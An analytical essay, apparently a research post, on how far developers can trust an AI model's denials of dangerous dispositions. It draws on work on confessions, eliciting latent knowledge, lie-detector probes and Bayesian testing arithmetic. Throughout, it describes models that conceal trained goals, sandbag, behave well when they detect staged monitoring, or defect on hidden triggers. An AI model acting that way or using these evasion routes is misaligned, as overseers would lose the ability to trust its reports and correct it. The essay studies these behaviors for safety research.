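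In evaluations designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. It would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak reward model. The trained model's answers got worse as it learned to exploit the weakness, but its confessions became more accurate, because admitting the cheating was the easiest way to score well on them. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected. It calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

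Confessing to a past act is much easier for a model than forecasting a future one. The past act is in the transcript, where the model can reread it and a person can check the confession against it. The model can also read a secret objective in its system prompt, even if it hasn't acted on it yet. But when a developer asks what a model would do if the monitoring went down, the context may contain no evidence of the answer, and untrained models did badly at such forecasts.

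Confessions fit most naturally into testing, where they can reveal failures that the judge misses. Suppose a judge misses half of all failures, and the model confesses to 80% of the ones the judge missed. The combined miss rate falls to 10%, and the number of clean tests needed for a limit of one in a million falls from 6 million to about 3.3 million. That reduction is useful, but confessions can't reveal failures whose triggers never appear in the tests, because the model hasn't yet done anything to confess.

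### Behavior that nobody implanted

Most of these experiments rely on behavior that researchers put into the model or wrote into its instructions, because they needed to know the right answer to check the model's report. But an implanted behavior may be unusually easy to report. Short training on one theme leaves a clear mark on the model's activations, and researchers can compare the model with its earlier version. A disposition that emerged gradually over months of reinforcement learning may have no single direction in the activations and no clean earlier version for comparison. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested only models fine-tuned on written examples and left reinforcement learning to future work.

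Results for the two behaviors already in Shenoy and colleagues' original model support the same conclusion. The adapter could still get the model to report them, which is surprising because every copy had them and nothing in the training had marked them as unusual. But the model answered correctly less than half as often as when the same behaviors were added later. If 8% of answers are correct, a developer would need 36 independent answers for a 95% chance of getting at least one correct report, and would then have to pick it out from the false ones. These two behaviors had also been implanted, only earlier.

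Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, come closest to the natural case. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, most of which other people had presumably made for ordinary purposes. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. To find out which models this had happened to, they ran each model and its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime, and had a judge rate how fully each reply complied, from 1 to 5. They used the change in the average rating as the correct answer to the question of whether the model had become safer or riskier.

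They then trained adapters to give these answers. The adapters also worked on models and categories left out of the training, so a model can learn to report at least some side effects that nobody planned. A new adapter design that handles the original model's activations separately from the changes made by fine-tuning generally beat the standard one. This is the most promising result for a developer, but the test that Blandfort and Pawar applied to self-predictions is relevant here too, because if fine-tuning usually makes models riskier, an adapter can often be right by answering "riskier" without learning anything about the particular model.

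A researcher who implants a behavior in a model already knows the right answer to questions about it, but Yoshida and colleagues studied natural dispositions, so they had to run tests to find the right answers. For willingness to answer harmful requests, 1,523 prompts per model are enough. To label 213 models for a natural behavior at the limit of one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million tests per model, or 639 million in all, and nearly every model would be labeled as not having shown the behavior. Even the behaviors that Shenoy and colleagues call rare appeared in 6% to 15% of the training examples, around 100,000 times that limit.

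## What if the model knows what it would do and does not say?

A model that denies a habit it has may lack accurate information about its behavior, or may have that information and not report it. If a developer asks "Would you disable your monitoring?" and the model answers "no", the developer can't tell whether the answer is true, mistaken or dishonest. Either ignorance or concealment could explain the flattering answers that models give about themselves.

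Researchers can demonstrate concealment when the hidden belief affects something else the model does. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to treat every user as a woman and to deny doing so. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used the feminine form "je suis allée". When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender. A disposition to sabotage a task when the monitoring fails may not produce such evidence, because it may not affect anything the model does until then.

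### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues introduced eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge the AI's plans by a video that it predicts. Its predictor first works out what will happen in the vault and then what the camera will show. To learn what the predictor worked out in the first step, the developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

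The developers train the reporter on easy cases, where the AI running the vault is weak enough that people can follow its plans and spot any tampering. People write down the right answers, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. The developers hope it will also answer honestly about plans too complicated for anyone to follow.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator reports what a person who saw the video would believe. In the easy cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers. But if a plan swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond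 is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

Errors in the training answers make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong because the video is misleading. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,950, so training favors the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which somebody can describe a plausible failure. They don't claim that training would produce a human simulator, and they think it isn't obvious which reporter training would find if people make no mistakes. A human simulator has learned to give the answers that people would give, so a model with no plan to deceive anybody can still fail to report what it knows.

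### When the question is about the model itself

A developer can label many questions about a model's own conduct with the correct answers by testing the model. For example, it can ask whether the model would give in to an insistent user, then stage the situation 100 times and count how often the model gives in. But it can't stage the situations in the decisive questions, such as what the model would do if it saw the factors of RSA-2048.

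A reporter that has learned from the staged cases might report what the model expects to do, or what the developers would conclude from their test records. The two answers match in every case the developers have staged, but they could differ for RSA-2048. There, the first kind of reporter might answer "I would sabotage the task", while the second would answer "I would carry on as usual", because nothing in the records suggests otherwise.

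Some of the labels may also be wrong in a way the model can predict. Suppose the developer stages a monitoring failure, but the model detects that the monitoring is still running and behaves well. The developer then records that the model would keep working during a monitoring failure. If it would sabotage the task in a real failure, training penalizes it for saying so. Repeating the staged failure in the same way would only add more false labels.

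A model that is hiding a plan could also tell the truth whenever it expects the developer to check its answer and lie otherwise, and it would get a perfect score in training.

### What the causal-model paper proves

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress toward a solution or get a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) made part of the difficulty precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are the AI's decisions, and one is its reward. In one example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether an answer about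 sunshine is right.

A training method solves ELK, on their definition, if it produces an AI that can answer questions about any variable, performs as well as possible however circumstances change, and answers honestly. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes)

for every possible value ŷ, where the probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world. In other words, it gives its best guess.

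The first result is encouraging. If an AI is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty. But the evaluator, the person or system that grades the answers, can be wrong. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible will report what the evaluator believes. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the method may still produce an AI that does this, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some other circumstances and the method does not favor one equally capable AI over another.

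This last result, the impossibility theorem, is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but not how likely dishonesty is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look at more than the AI's behavior, such as what happens inside the network.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables and understand each question the same way. Without these assumptions, ELK would presumably be even harder. The first two results also require that the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward. That requirement poorly fits questions about the AI's own conduct, because an admission could lead the developer to retrain it, which would change its behavior.

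Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty is also unsuited to rare failures. Suppose a model believes there is a 30% chance that it would sabotage a task if the monitoring went down. If asked whether it would, "no" is its best guess and so counts as honest. That is even clearer for a failure rate of one in a million. The developer therefore has to ask for a probability, and Friedl and colleagues accept that the definition would have to change for such questions. Proper scoring rules could reward the model for reporting the probability it believes, but applying them requires knowing what happened, and that information is missing in the decisive cases.

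### Reading beliefs from activations

Talking to a model doesn't always reveal what it is hiding. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an exercise in which investigators without access to the models' internals couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Examining a model's internals can reveal more. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to admit that it knew the user's gender, but its activations showed strong signals for "female".

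To build a probe that detects lies, researchers need examples already labeled as honest or dishonest, which they usually get from facts that people can check. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, some of which were trained on simple true and false statements. The developer then has to hope that the probe will also detect lies that nobody can check. Like the reporter in the vault, the probe has to generalize from easy cases to hard ones, and it could likewise learn to detect what people would call false instead of what the model believes to be false.

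Cooney and colleagues at AISI compared how well detectors catch lies that models are prompted to tell and lies that they are trained to tell. They gave 13 models hidden behaviors of seven kinds, including a belief about the user's gender, and trained them to deny these behaviors. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.50. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the models' answer probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained lies. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

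A much larger set of examples seems to help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the text or common knowledge shows whether the final statement is false. In many of them, an assistant gives a right or wrong answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. The researchers then tried the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. They used models with seven of AISI's hidden behaviors and one that the researchers added, and compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it didn't have.

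The table shows how many lies each probe caught. The first row is for a well-known probe from 2025, whose developers had reported catching at least 96% of lies. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and got the lower figure in the table after correcting it.

| What the model lied about | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted deception, 2025 probe as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% |
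| Politically sensitive facts, two of the probes by Hollinsworth and colleagues on larger Qwen models | 86% to 100% | at most 4% |
| The model's own hidden goal, median of eight models | 40% | 2% |
| The easiest of the eight: steering customers to one cloud company | 94% | 2% |
| The hardest of the eight: deliberate mistakes in mathematics | 5% | 2% |

No researcher planted the political lies. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive questions, and the probes could usually detect when a model did so against its own belief. The researchers used only answers that a judge considered clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes the task easier. Lies about the model's own goals were mostly harder to catch than these lies about the world.

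A probe that catches 40% of lies with 2% false alarms passes 98% of honest denials and 60% of false ones. Passing it therefore multiplies the odds that a denial is honest by only about 1.6. Hollinsworth and colleagues caught almost as many lies, 39%, by asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing how likely it was to answer "yes" or "no". They also tried an activation oracle, a model that answers ordinary questions about another model's activations, which caught 43%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) had found that such a model beat earlier methods of reading secrets from activations.

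Other detectors perform worse in use than their headline scores suggest. One probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for spotting false statements by AI agents. It caught 56.8% of the bad runs with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the researchers cut false alarms to 1%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that recognized prompted lies almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of the lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told without any instruction, and 2% of those told by a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper describes the missed lies as subtle and doesn't treat them as strong evidence that the detector is broken.

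### Lies that aren't lies

A detector can also find nothing because the model isn't lying. The model that steers customers to a cloud company, called Bird Labs, does so only when its system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, and it behaves normally for users on the free plan. When a business customer asked about the hidden goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials. When a free user asked, the model gave the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal when it is talking to free users.

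If the model's disposition to defect comes with a persona that only the trigger brings out, a developer who asks its questions before release may be questioning a different persona, which sincerely knows nothing about that disposition. Context can matter a lot. For the model that makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the researchers had the model answer a mathematics question wrongly before asking about its goal. But a developer can put such an example into the conversation only if it knows the trigger and can stage it.

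This problem also affects the research on detectors. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven earlier families of models built to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. If a model has only learned to give a certain reply, a detector that finds no lie may be right. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a related flaw in older tests of honesty, which often did not distinguish lack of knowledge from deception.

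Researchers also can't easily fix this by checking the model's beliefs first, because showing what a model believes, which they must do to show that it is lying, is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore use only models whose lies are detectable in at least one way. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for instance, kept only lies that the models' written reasoning revealed. Such a test would leave out a model that never writes down its plan, which might be the most dangerous kind.

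Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may help auditors find problems but are far from supporting a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal to copy itself elsewhere". Hollinsworth and colleagues' newer probes did better on most of the same hidden behaviors but still missed too many lies to support such a claim.

### Asking a separate predictor

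If an agent might lie about itself, a developer could ask a different system that has no reason to lie. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how probable a statement is, given all its data, and has no goals of its own.

The predictor's training data separates facts from claims. A measurement or a proven theorem goes in as a fact, while most other text goes in as "someone wrote this", along with the source and date. When people later ask about a statement in the form used for facts, the predictor should estimate whether the statement is true rather than what a person would say about it. Training compares its predictions only with this fixed data and never rewards it for what happens after a prediction. A developer could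 give it an agent's records and ask how likely the agent is to disable its monitoring in a given situation. A guardrail could also use it to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio concedes that this isn't a complete solution, because the predictor might know something and still answer "unknown". He argues that its confident answers could be trusted, given enough data and computing power. People would ask about uncertain events by turning them into statements about probabilities, such as "the probability of this harm is between 0.9 and 0.95". A developer could ask whether the probability that an agent defects in one episode is below one in a million, and refuse to release the agent unless the predictor's answer is a confident yes.

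A developer can rely on that "yes" only if training doesn't produce a predictor that distorts its answers to influence people. Bengio compares the chance of getting such a predictor to the chance of winning at Go by playing at random. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Manipulating people would similarly take many coordinated errors, which the training does not reward. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, but their proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. It also doesn't cover unintended errors caused by too little data or computing power. One such error would be enough to mislead a developer who releases an agent based on a single answer.

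The predictor must also interpret the questions as people do. Asked which part might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of unobserved variables might drift, though he has arguments that it shouldn't. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to this kind of system. In Bengio's worst case, the predictor confirms only what people could have worked out themselves and answers "unknown" to everything else. That would be much safer than a human simulator that confidently reports that the diamond is in the vault. But this outcome depends on keeping false statements out of the data marked as fact. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for sorting the data but don't give a finished method.

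I think the most serious problem is that the predictor may lack the information it needs. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee concerns what the data supports, which may not be the truth. If a careful schemer and a harmless model would produce identical records, those records can't change the probability the predictor assigns to scheming. If that probability starts at 10%, it will still be 10% after a million clean transcripts. To do better, the predictor would need to interpret the agent's weights or activations.

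### What a full solution would leave open

If ELK were completely solved, every model would report its real beliefs and concealment would no longer be a problem. A model that knew it would act catastrophically on seeing the factors of RSA-2048 would say so. This would be a large improvement, but several of the conditions for relying on a model's denial don't depend on its honesty.

If a model has no belief about its future conduct, it has nothing to report, and if its belief is false, its honest report will be false too. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate reports and disallows a good goal. His decision is honest, and being more honest would not correct it. Similarly, a model might sincerely put its failure rate at one in a billion when it is really one in 10,000. Its answer would not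 provide a valid bound on p. Over 100 million episodes, it would fail about 10,000 times, whereas at the rate it reported it would probably never fail.

How much this matters depends on whether dangerous models know they are dangerous. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them. But they point out that a model may need to know its goal in many different situations to pursue a complicated plan over many episodes without getting caught. If so, solving ELK would help most with the models people fear most, and much less with models that defect without knowing beforehand that they would.

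A model may also be unable to foresee the consequences of what it does. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan for the vault that involves building a second AI, smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what this "child" AI will do, only that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, much as Magnus Carlsen's opponent can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. A predictor that tracks only what it needs for the video may then stop tracking the real diamond. If it does, even a perfect direct translator would answer that the diamond is in the vault, whatever the child AI had done with it.

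People could ask instead whether the plan creates an AI that might tamper with the cameras, and the translator would answer usefully. But they would have to think of that question, and a cleverer plan might require another. One commenter objected that an AI can't carry out a treacherous plan using facts it doesn't know. The post's author replied that the part of the system that chooses the plan may know things the predictor doesn't. After another commenter suggested giving the reporter access to both parts, the author agreed that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a system.

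That access doesn't help when no part of the system encodes what will happen. An agent that intends to leave its monitoring alone might hand part of its task to a more capable model, or train a successor, and be unable to predict what either will do. The developer therefore has to ask the agent what other systems it might start or build, and test or question those systems too.

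## How reliable must the answer be, and how much testing does it save?

No method of asking a model about its own conduct gets the truth every time, so a developer has to find out how often a method fails before relying on it. If a model says it would defect in one episode in a million, the developer could check by running the model and counting defections. By the rule of three, that takes about 3 million tests without a defection, and a developer who could run that many wouldn't need to ask the model.

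Smaller tests can't distinguish an accurate answer from a badly wrong one. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and one way of asking the model gives one in a million while another gives one in a billion. Ten thousand test episodes will almost certainly contain no failures, which is consistent with both answers.

Squared error hardly separates the answers either, because its penalty for the second one is only about one trillionth. The ratio-based measure that Wu and Hilton used instead is called the Itakura-Saito loss. For a true rate r and a stated rate s, it is

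r/s − ln(r/s) − 1

The Itakura-Saito loss is zero for a correct answer, about 992 for an answer that is 1,000 times too low, and about 5.9 for one that is 1,000 times too high, so it penalizes underestimating the risk far more than overestimating it. Squared error and the Itakura-Saito loss are both special cases of the loss that Parulekar and Liu introduced, with the constant ε set to zero and the exponent a set to 0 for squared error and 2 for Itakura-Saito. But all these losses compare an answer with the true rate, which the developer doesn't know.

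### Checking many answers at once

A developer can learn more from the same episodes by asking about many rare behaviors and checking for all of them. Wu and Hilton did this with 256 tokens. They used a single set of runs to find the tokens' true rates, and judged each estimation method by its average loss over all 256.

Pooling answers can also greatly reduce the number of episodes needed to check them. Suppose a developer asks a model about 1,000 harmless oddities, such as ending a reply with a particular unusual word, and the model estimates that each occurs once in a million episodes. If these estimates are right, 10,000 episodes should contain about ten oddities in total. If they contain 100, the estimates are about ten times too low on average. Checking a single estimate would take millions of episodes.

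The total shows only whether the answers are right on average. If 999 of the oddities never occur and the last one occurs once in 1,000 episodes, 10,000 episodes will still contain about ten. (The developer would at least notice that all ten were the same.)

A bigger difficulty is that the known rates don't include the rate of defection, which is the one the developer wants. If the model's answers about harmless oddities, such as unusual words, are consistently ten times too low, the developer can multiply its answer about defection by ten, but this assumes that the model makes the same error about both. A model that plans to defect might also answer all 1,000 harmless questions honestly and lie about defection.

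### Counting models instead of episodes

A developer can instead ask whether the model has a dangerous disposition at all. The method either flags the model or clears it, and the developer can measure the miss rate by testing the method on model organisms.

If the method catches all 60 organisms, its miss rate is at most about 5% with 95% confidence. This is the same calculation as for clean tests, with models in place of episodes. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the method would have to catch about 30,000 organisms without a miss. So the developer still needs a large sample, and someone has to train every model in it.

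Existing collections are far smaller than that. Even a perfect record on all 682 models that Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned would leave a limit of 0.44%. A perfect record on the 56 models in *AuditBench* would give a limit of 5.2%, but those models have only 14 distinct hidden behaviors. If a method always misses certain behaviors, the developer can count only 14 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 19%.

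Some organisms also don't do what their makers intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the AuditBench models, using criteria fixed in advance. An organism had to show its hidden behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of an ordinary Qwen3-14B model by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% interval. Only seven passed. The paper's auditing method worked on all seven, but seven models are too few to bound its miss rate below about 35%. If other collections are similar, a developer would have to build about 111 organisms to get 60 usable ones.

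Checks like this one are necessary, but they select for strong behaviors, which models seem to report more easily. Test models that confess when asked would also make a method look better than it is. *AuditBench* points out that such models are trivial to detect and don't resemble concealed misalignment, so test models have to resist direct questioning.

Even with good model organisms, the measured miss rate applies only to models like them, and a frontier model isn't a random draw from a set of briefly fine-tuned copies. Adding 30,000 more such copies would give a developer a very precise miss rate for those copies, but the developer could still be badly wrong about the frontier model.

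Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate experiment. To show that the rate is at most 2%, the developer has to test the method on 149 harmless models without it flagging any, and has to be confident that those models are harmless.

### What a denial is worth

As an illustration, suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has a dangerous disposition. The developer's method of asking the model has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The model denies having such a disposition, and the method accepts the denial.

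Out of 10,000 models like this one, 500 would be dangerous, and the method would clear 25 of them. It would also clear 9,310 of the 9,500 benign models. The probability that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore

25 / (25 + 9,310) ≈ 0.27%

The same result follows from odds. Before the answer, the odds that the model is dangerous are 5 to 95, or about 0.0526. A benign model passes the interview 98% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time, so a denial is 98/5 = 19.6 times as likely from a benign model. This number is the likelihood ratio, the same thing as the Bayes factor used for red-teaming. Dividing the initial odds by 19.6 gives odds of about 0.00269 after a denial.

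When the method clears a model, the miss rate matters far more than the false-alarm rate. If the method flagged 20% of benign models instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio would fall only from 19.6 to 16. Halving the miss rate would double the ratio. False alarms matter more when the method flags a model as dangerous. In the example, it would flag 475 dangerous models and 190 benign ones, so a flag would raise the probability of danger from 5% to 71%.

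A reduction from 5% to 0.27% is impressive, but 0.27% is still about 2,700 times one in a million. The two figures also measure different things, since 0.27% is the probability that the model is dangerous and one in a million is how often a model fails. If a dangerous model might defect in every episode, the developer must treat the next episode as having a 0.27% chance of catastrophe. To reduce that chance to one in a million by asking alone, the developer would need a miss rate of about one in 54,000. Demonstrating that rate would require testing about 160,000 organisms without a miss.

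### Adding clean tests

The developer can do much better by combining the denial with tests. Assume that a benign model has p = 0, and that a dangerous one fails at some unknown rate x, which is the same in testing and deployment. Let O be the odds that the model is dangerous before testing. A benign model always passes n tests, and a dangerous one passes with probability (1 − x)^n. After n clean tests, the odds are therefore

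O × (1 − x)^n

The expected failure rate is the probability that the model is dangerous multiplied by x. A probability is never larger than the corresponding odds, so

expected failure rate ≤ O × x × (1 − x)^n

Since nobody knows x, the developer should assume the least favorable value. If x is large, a dangerous model would almost certainly have failed a test. If x is tiny, the model will seldom do any harm. The worst value lies in between, where the derivative of x × (1 − x)^n is zero:

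(1 − x)^n − n × x × (1 − x)^(n−1) = 0, which gives x = 1/(n + 1)

With this x, the expression x × (1 − x)^n equals

(1/n) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))^(n+1)

The second factor is always less than 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The result is

expected failure rate ≤ O / (e × n)

The limit also holds if the developer's doubts are spread over many values of x, because no value gives a higher result than the worst one.

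Without the denial, O is 0.0526, and it takes about 19,400 clean tests to bring the expected failure rate down to one in a million. With the denial, O is 0.00269, and about 990 tests are enough. The number of tests is proportional to O, so the denial divides it by the likelihood ratio, 19.6.

Existing methods would save much less. The probe that caught 40% of lies about hidden goals gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so the developer would still need about 11,900 tests.

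The money saved depends on what each test costs. Running 18,400 fewer tests saves about $92,000 if each is a long agent episode costing $5, but only about $18 if each is a short reply costing a tenth of a cent, which wouldn't pay for one model organism.

### An expected rate is not an upper bound

The developer needs only 990 tests, rather than 3 million, because it is making a weaker claim. In the worst case, 990 clean tests and a denial from the model leave a 99.9% chance that the model never fails and a 0.1% chance that it fails about once in 990 episodes. The average failure rate is one in a million, but over 100 million episodes there is a one in 1,000 chance of about 100,000 catastrophic failures. The 990 tests by themselves support a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of only about one in 330.

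A Bayesian can also state a bound. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) contrasts the classical confidence statement with an assessor's own probability, given the tests, that the failure rate is below some limit. How much testing the model's denial saves depends a lot on which claim the developer wants to make. The table uses the same illustrative inputs as before and the least favorable x for each claim.

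| Claim | Clean tests without the denial | Clean tests with the denial |
|---|---|---|
| The expected failure rate is at most one in a million | about 19,400 | about 990 |
| There is a 99.9% probability that p is at most one in a million | about 4 million | about 1 million |
| The chance of any failure in 100 million episodes is at most 0.1% | about 1.85 billion | about 53 million |
| The tests alone give a 95% upper bound of one in a million | about 3 million | about 3 million |

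In the worst case for the 99.9% claim, a dangerous model fails just over once in a million episodes. It takes around a million tests to learn much about such a model. The model's denial replaces about 3 million tests here, so it cuts the total number of tests needed by a factor of 4 instead of 19.6.

The denial saves the most testing on the claim about the whole deployment. It reduces the number of tests the developer needs from about 18 per deployment episode to about one for every two episodes, which saves about $9 billion at $5 per test. The developer wouldn't need any tests for a looser target, because the chance of a failure can't exceed the chance that the model is dangerous, which is 5% without the denial and 0.27% with it, however long the deployment lasts.

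The denial can't change the classical bound, so a regulator who insists on that kind of evidence will require all 3 million tests.

### How software engineers use this reasoning

Engineers who assess safety-critical software call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, considers every prior distribution that fits those beliefs, and uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

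*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was partly a response to a dispute over the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The plant's protection software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, so the regulators reviewed the rest of the plant and accepted one in 1,000 instead. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone fairly confident of the stricter figure could treat the looser one as certain.

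Bishop and colleagues showed that, without test results, this reasoning requires very high confidence. To treat one in 1,000 as a safe figure for the failure rate, an expert must be 99.91% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. This is because the software might fail every time if the expert is wrong, so the worst-case expected failure rate can't be lower than the expert's doubt.

Clean tests quickly lower the worst-case expected failure rate. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that the software has no dangerous faults, but has no idea how often it would fail if it had them. Bishop and colleagues calculated that 1,000 clean tests reduce the rate from 10% to 0.0039%. The formula O/(e × n), where O is the odds that the software has dangerous faults (1 to 9 here) and n is the number of tests, gives 0.0041% because it is an approximation that errs on the side of caution.

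In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) studied essentially the model in the worked example, but calculated the chance of a future period of use without a failure. If there is a 50% chance that a car's software has no dangerous faults, and a fleet runs for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is above 80% even in the worst case. If the initial chance is 90%, the chance of another year without a failure is above 95%. As the forecast period gets longer, the worst case falls back toward the initial 50% or 90%, because a year without a failure is only weak evidence that the fleet could run for a century without one.

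They also warn against priors that look cautious but make the assessor confident after too few tests. An assessor who knows nothing about x might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This seems pessimistic because it implies that a dangerous system fails half the time on average. But testing would catch such a system almost immediately, so a few clean tests make the assessor very confident. In the worked example, this prior would cut the 990 tests to 51, and the saving would come from the assumption that dangerous models fail often.

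Both papers also note that a cautious prior for one claim may not be cautious for another, so every row of the table needs its own calculation.

### Where the inputs come from

The initial 5% is the weakest input. An assessor may have a good argument that a piece of software is likely to be perfect, such as a very simple design or a formal proof, but nobody can make that argument about a frontier model. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts judge probabilities well only when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A developer that has released a dozen models and can't be sure that any of them was benign gets almost no feedback.

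Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describes the same problem with safety standards. Good safety-critical software isn't expected to fail in operation, so assessors can't judge a standard by counting the failures it prevented.

If the initial probability were 20%, the developer would need about 4,700 clean tests with the denial, or 92,000 without it. Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledge in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the stated beliefs strongly influence the result when targets are very demanding, and they call for more work on when such beliefs are justified.

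Assuming that a benign model has p = 0 is also too generous, because a benign model can still make honest mistakes. If it deletes the wrong directory once in 100,000 episodes, the expected failure rate can't be much below one in 100,000, however many tests the model passes.

A single catastrophic test episode also invalidates the argument, because it proves that p isn't zero. A cautious assessor must then assume the model is very unreliable. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly perfect product after it fails, fix it and begin a new argument. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can continue the argument after a failure, but this requires more detailed prior beliefs and many more tests.

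The calculation treats the tests as independent. Salako and Muhammad report from earlier work that small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly.

### When the answer saves nothing

The formula O/(e × n) holds only if a dangerous model fails as often in testing as in deployment. If the tests never include the trigger, a dangerous model passes all of them, and the probability that the model is dangerous stays at 0.27% even after a billion clean tests.

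The denial is still evidence in this case. Suppose the trigger comes up in one deployment episode in 10,000 and always makes a dangerous model defect. The denial then lowers the expected failure rate from about 5 in a million to 0.27 in a million, which is enough to meet the target. But if the trigger comes up in one episode in ten, the expected rate is 270 in a million even with the denial. A developer that doesn't know the trigger usually can't tell which case applies.

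The developer can also lose the saving in testing if the interview and the tests fail on the same models. Multiplying their effects assumes that dangerous models which fool the interviewer are no better than other dangerous models at passing tests. That is doubtful, because a model careful enough to lie convincingly about its plans is probably also careful enough to behave well when it suspects it is being tested.

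In the extreme case, the 5% of dangerous models that fool the interviewer also recognize every test, while the other 95% fail both checks. Enough testing alone would eliminate the other 95% and leave a 0.26% chance that the model is dangerous. Tests and a denial together would leave a 0.27% chance, slightly higher because the interview also wrongly flags a few benign models. The denial adds nothing here because it only rules out dangerous models that the tests would have caught anyway.

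Even if only one in ten of the models that fool the interviewer can also recognize every test, there is still a chance of about 0.027% that the model can do both, no matter how many tests it passes. If such a model defected in every real episode, the expected failure rate would be 270 times the target.

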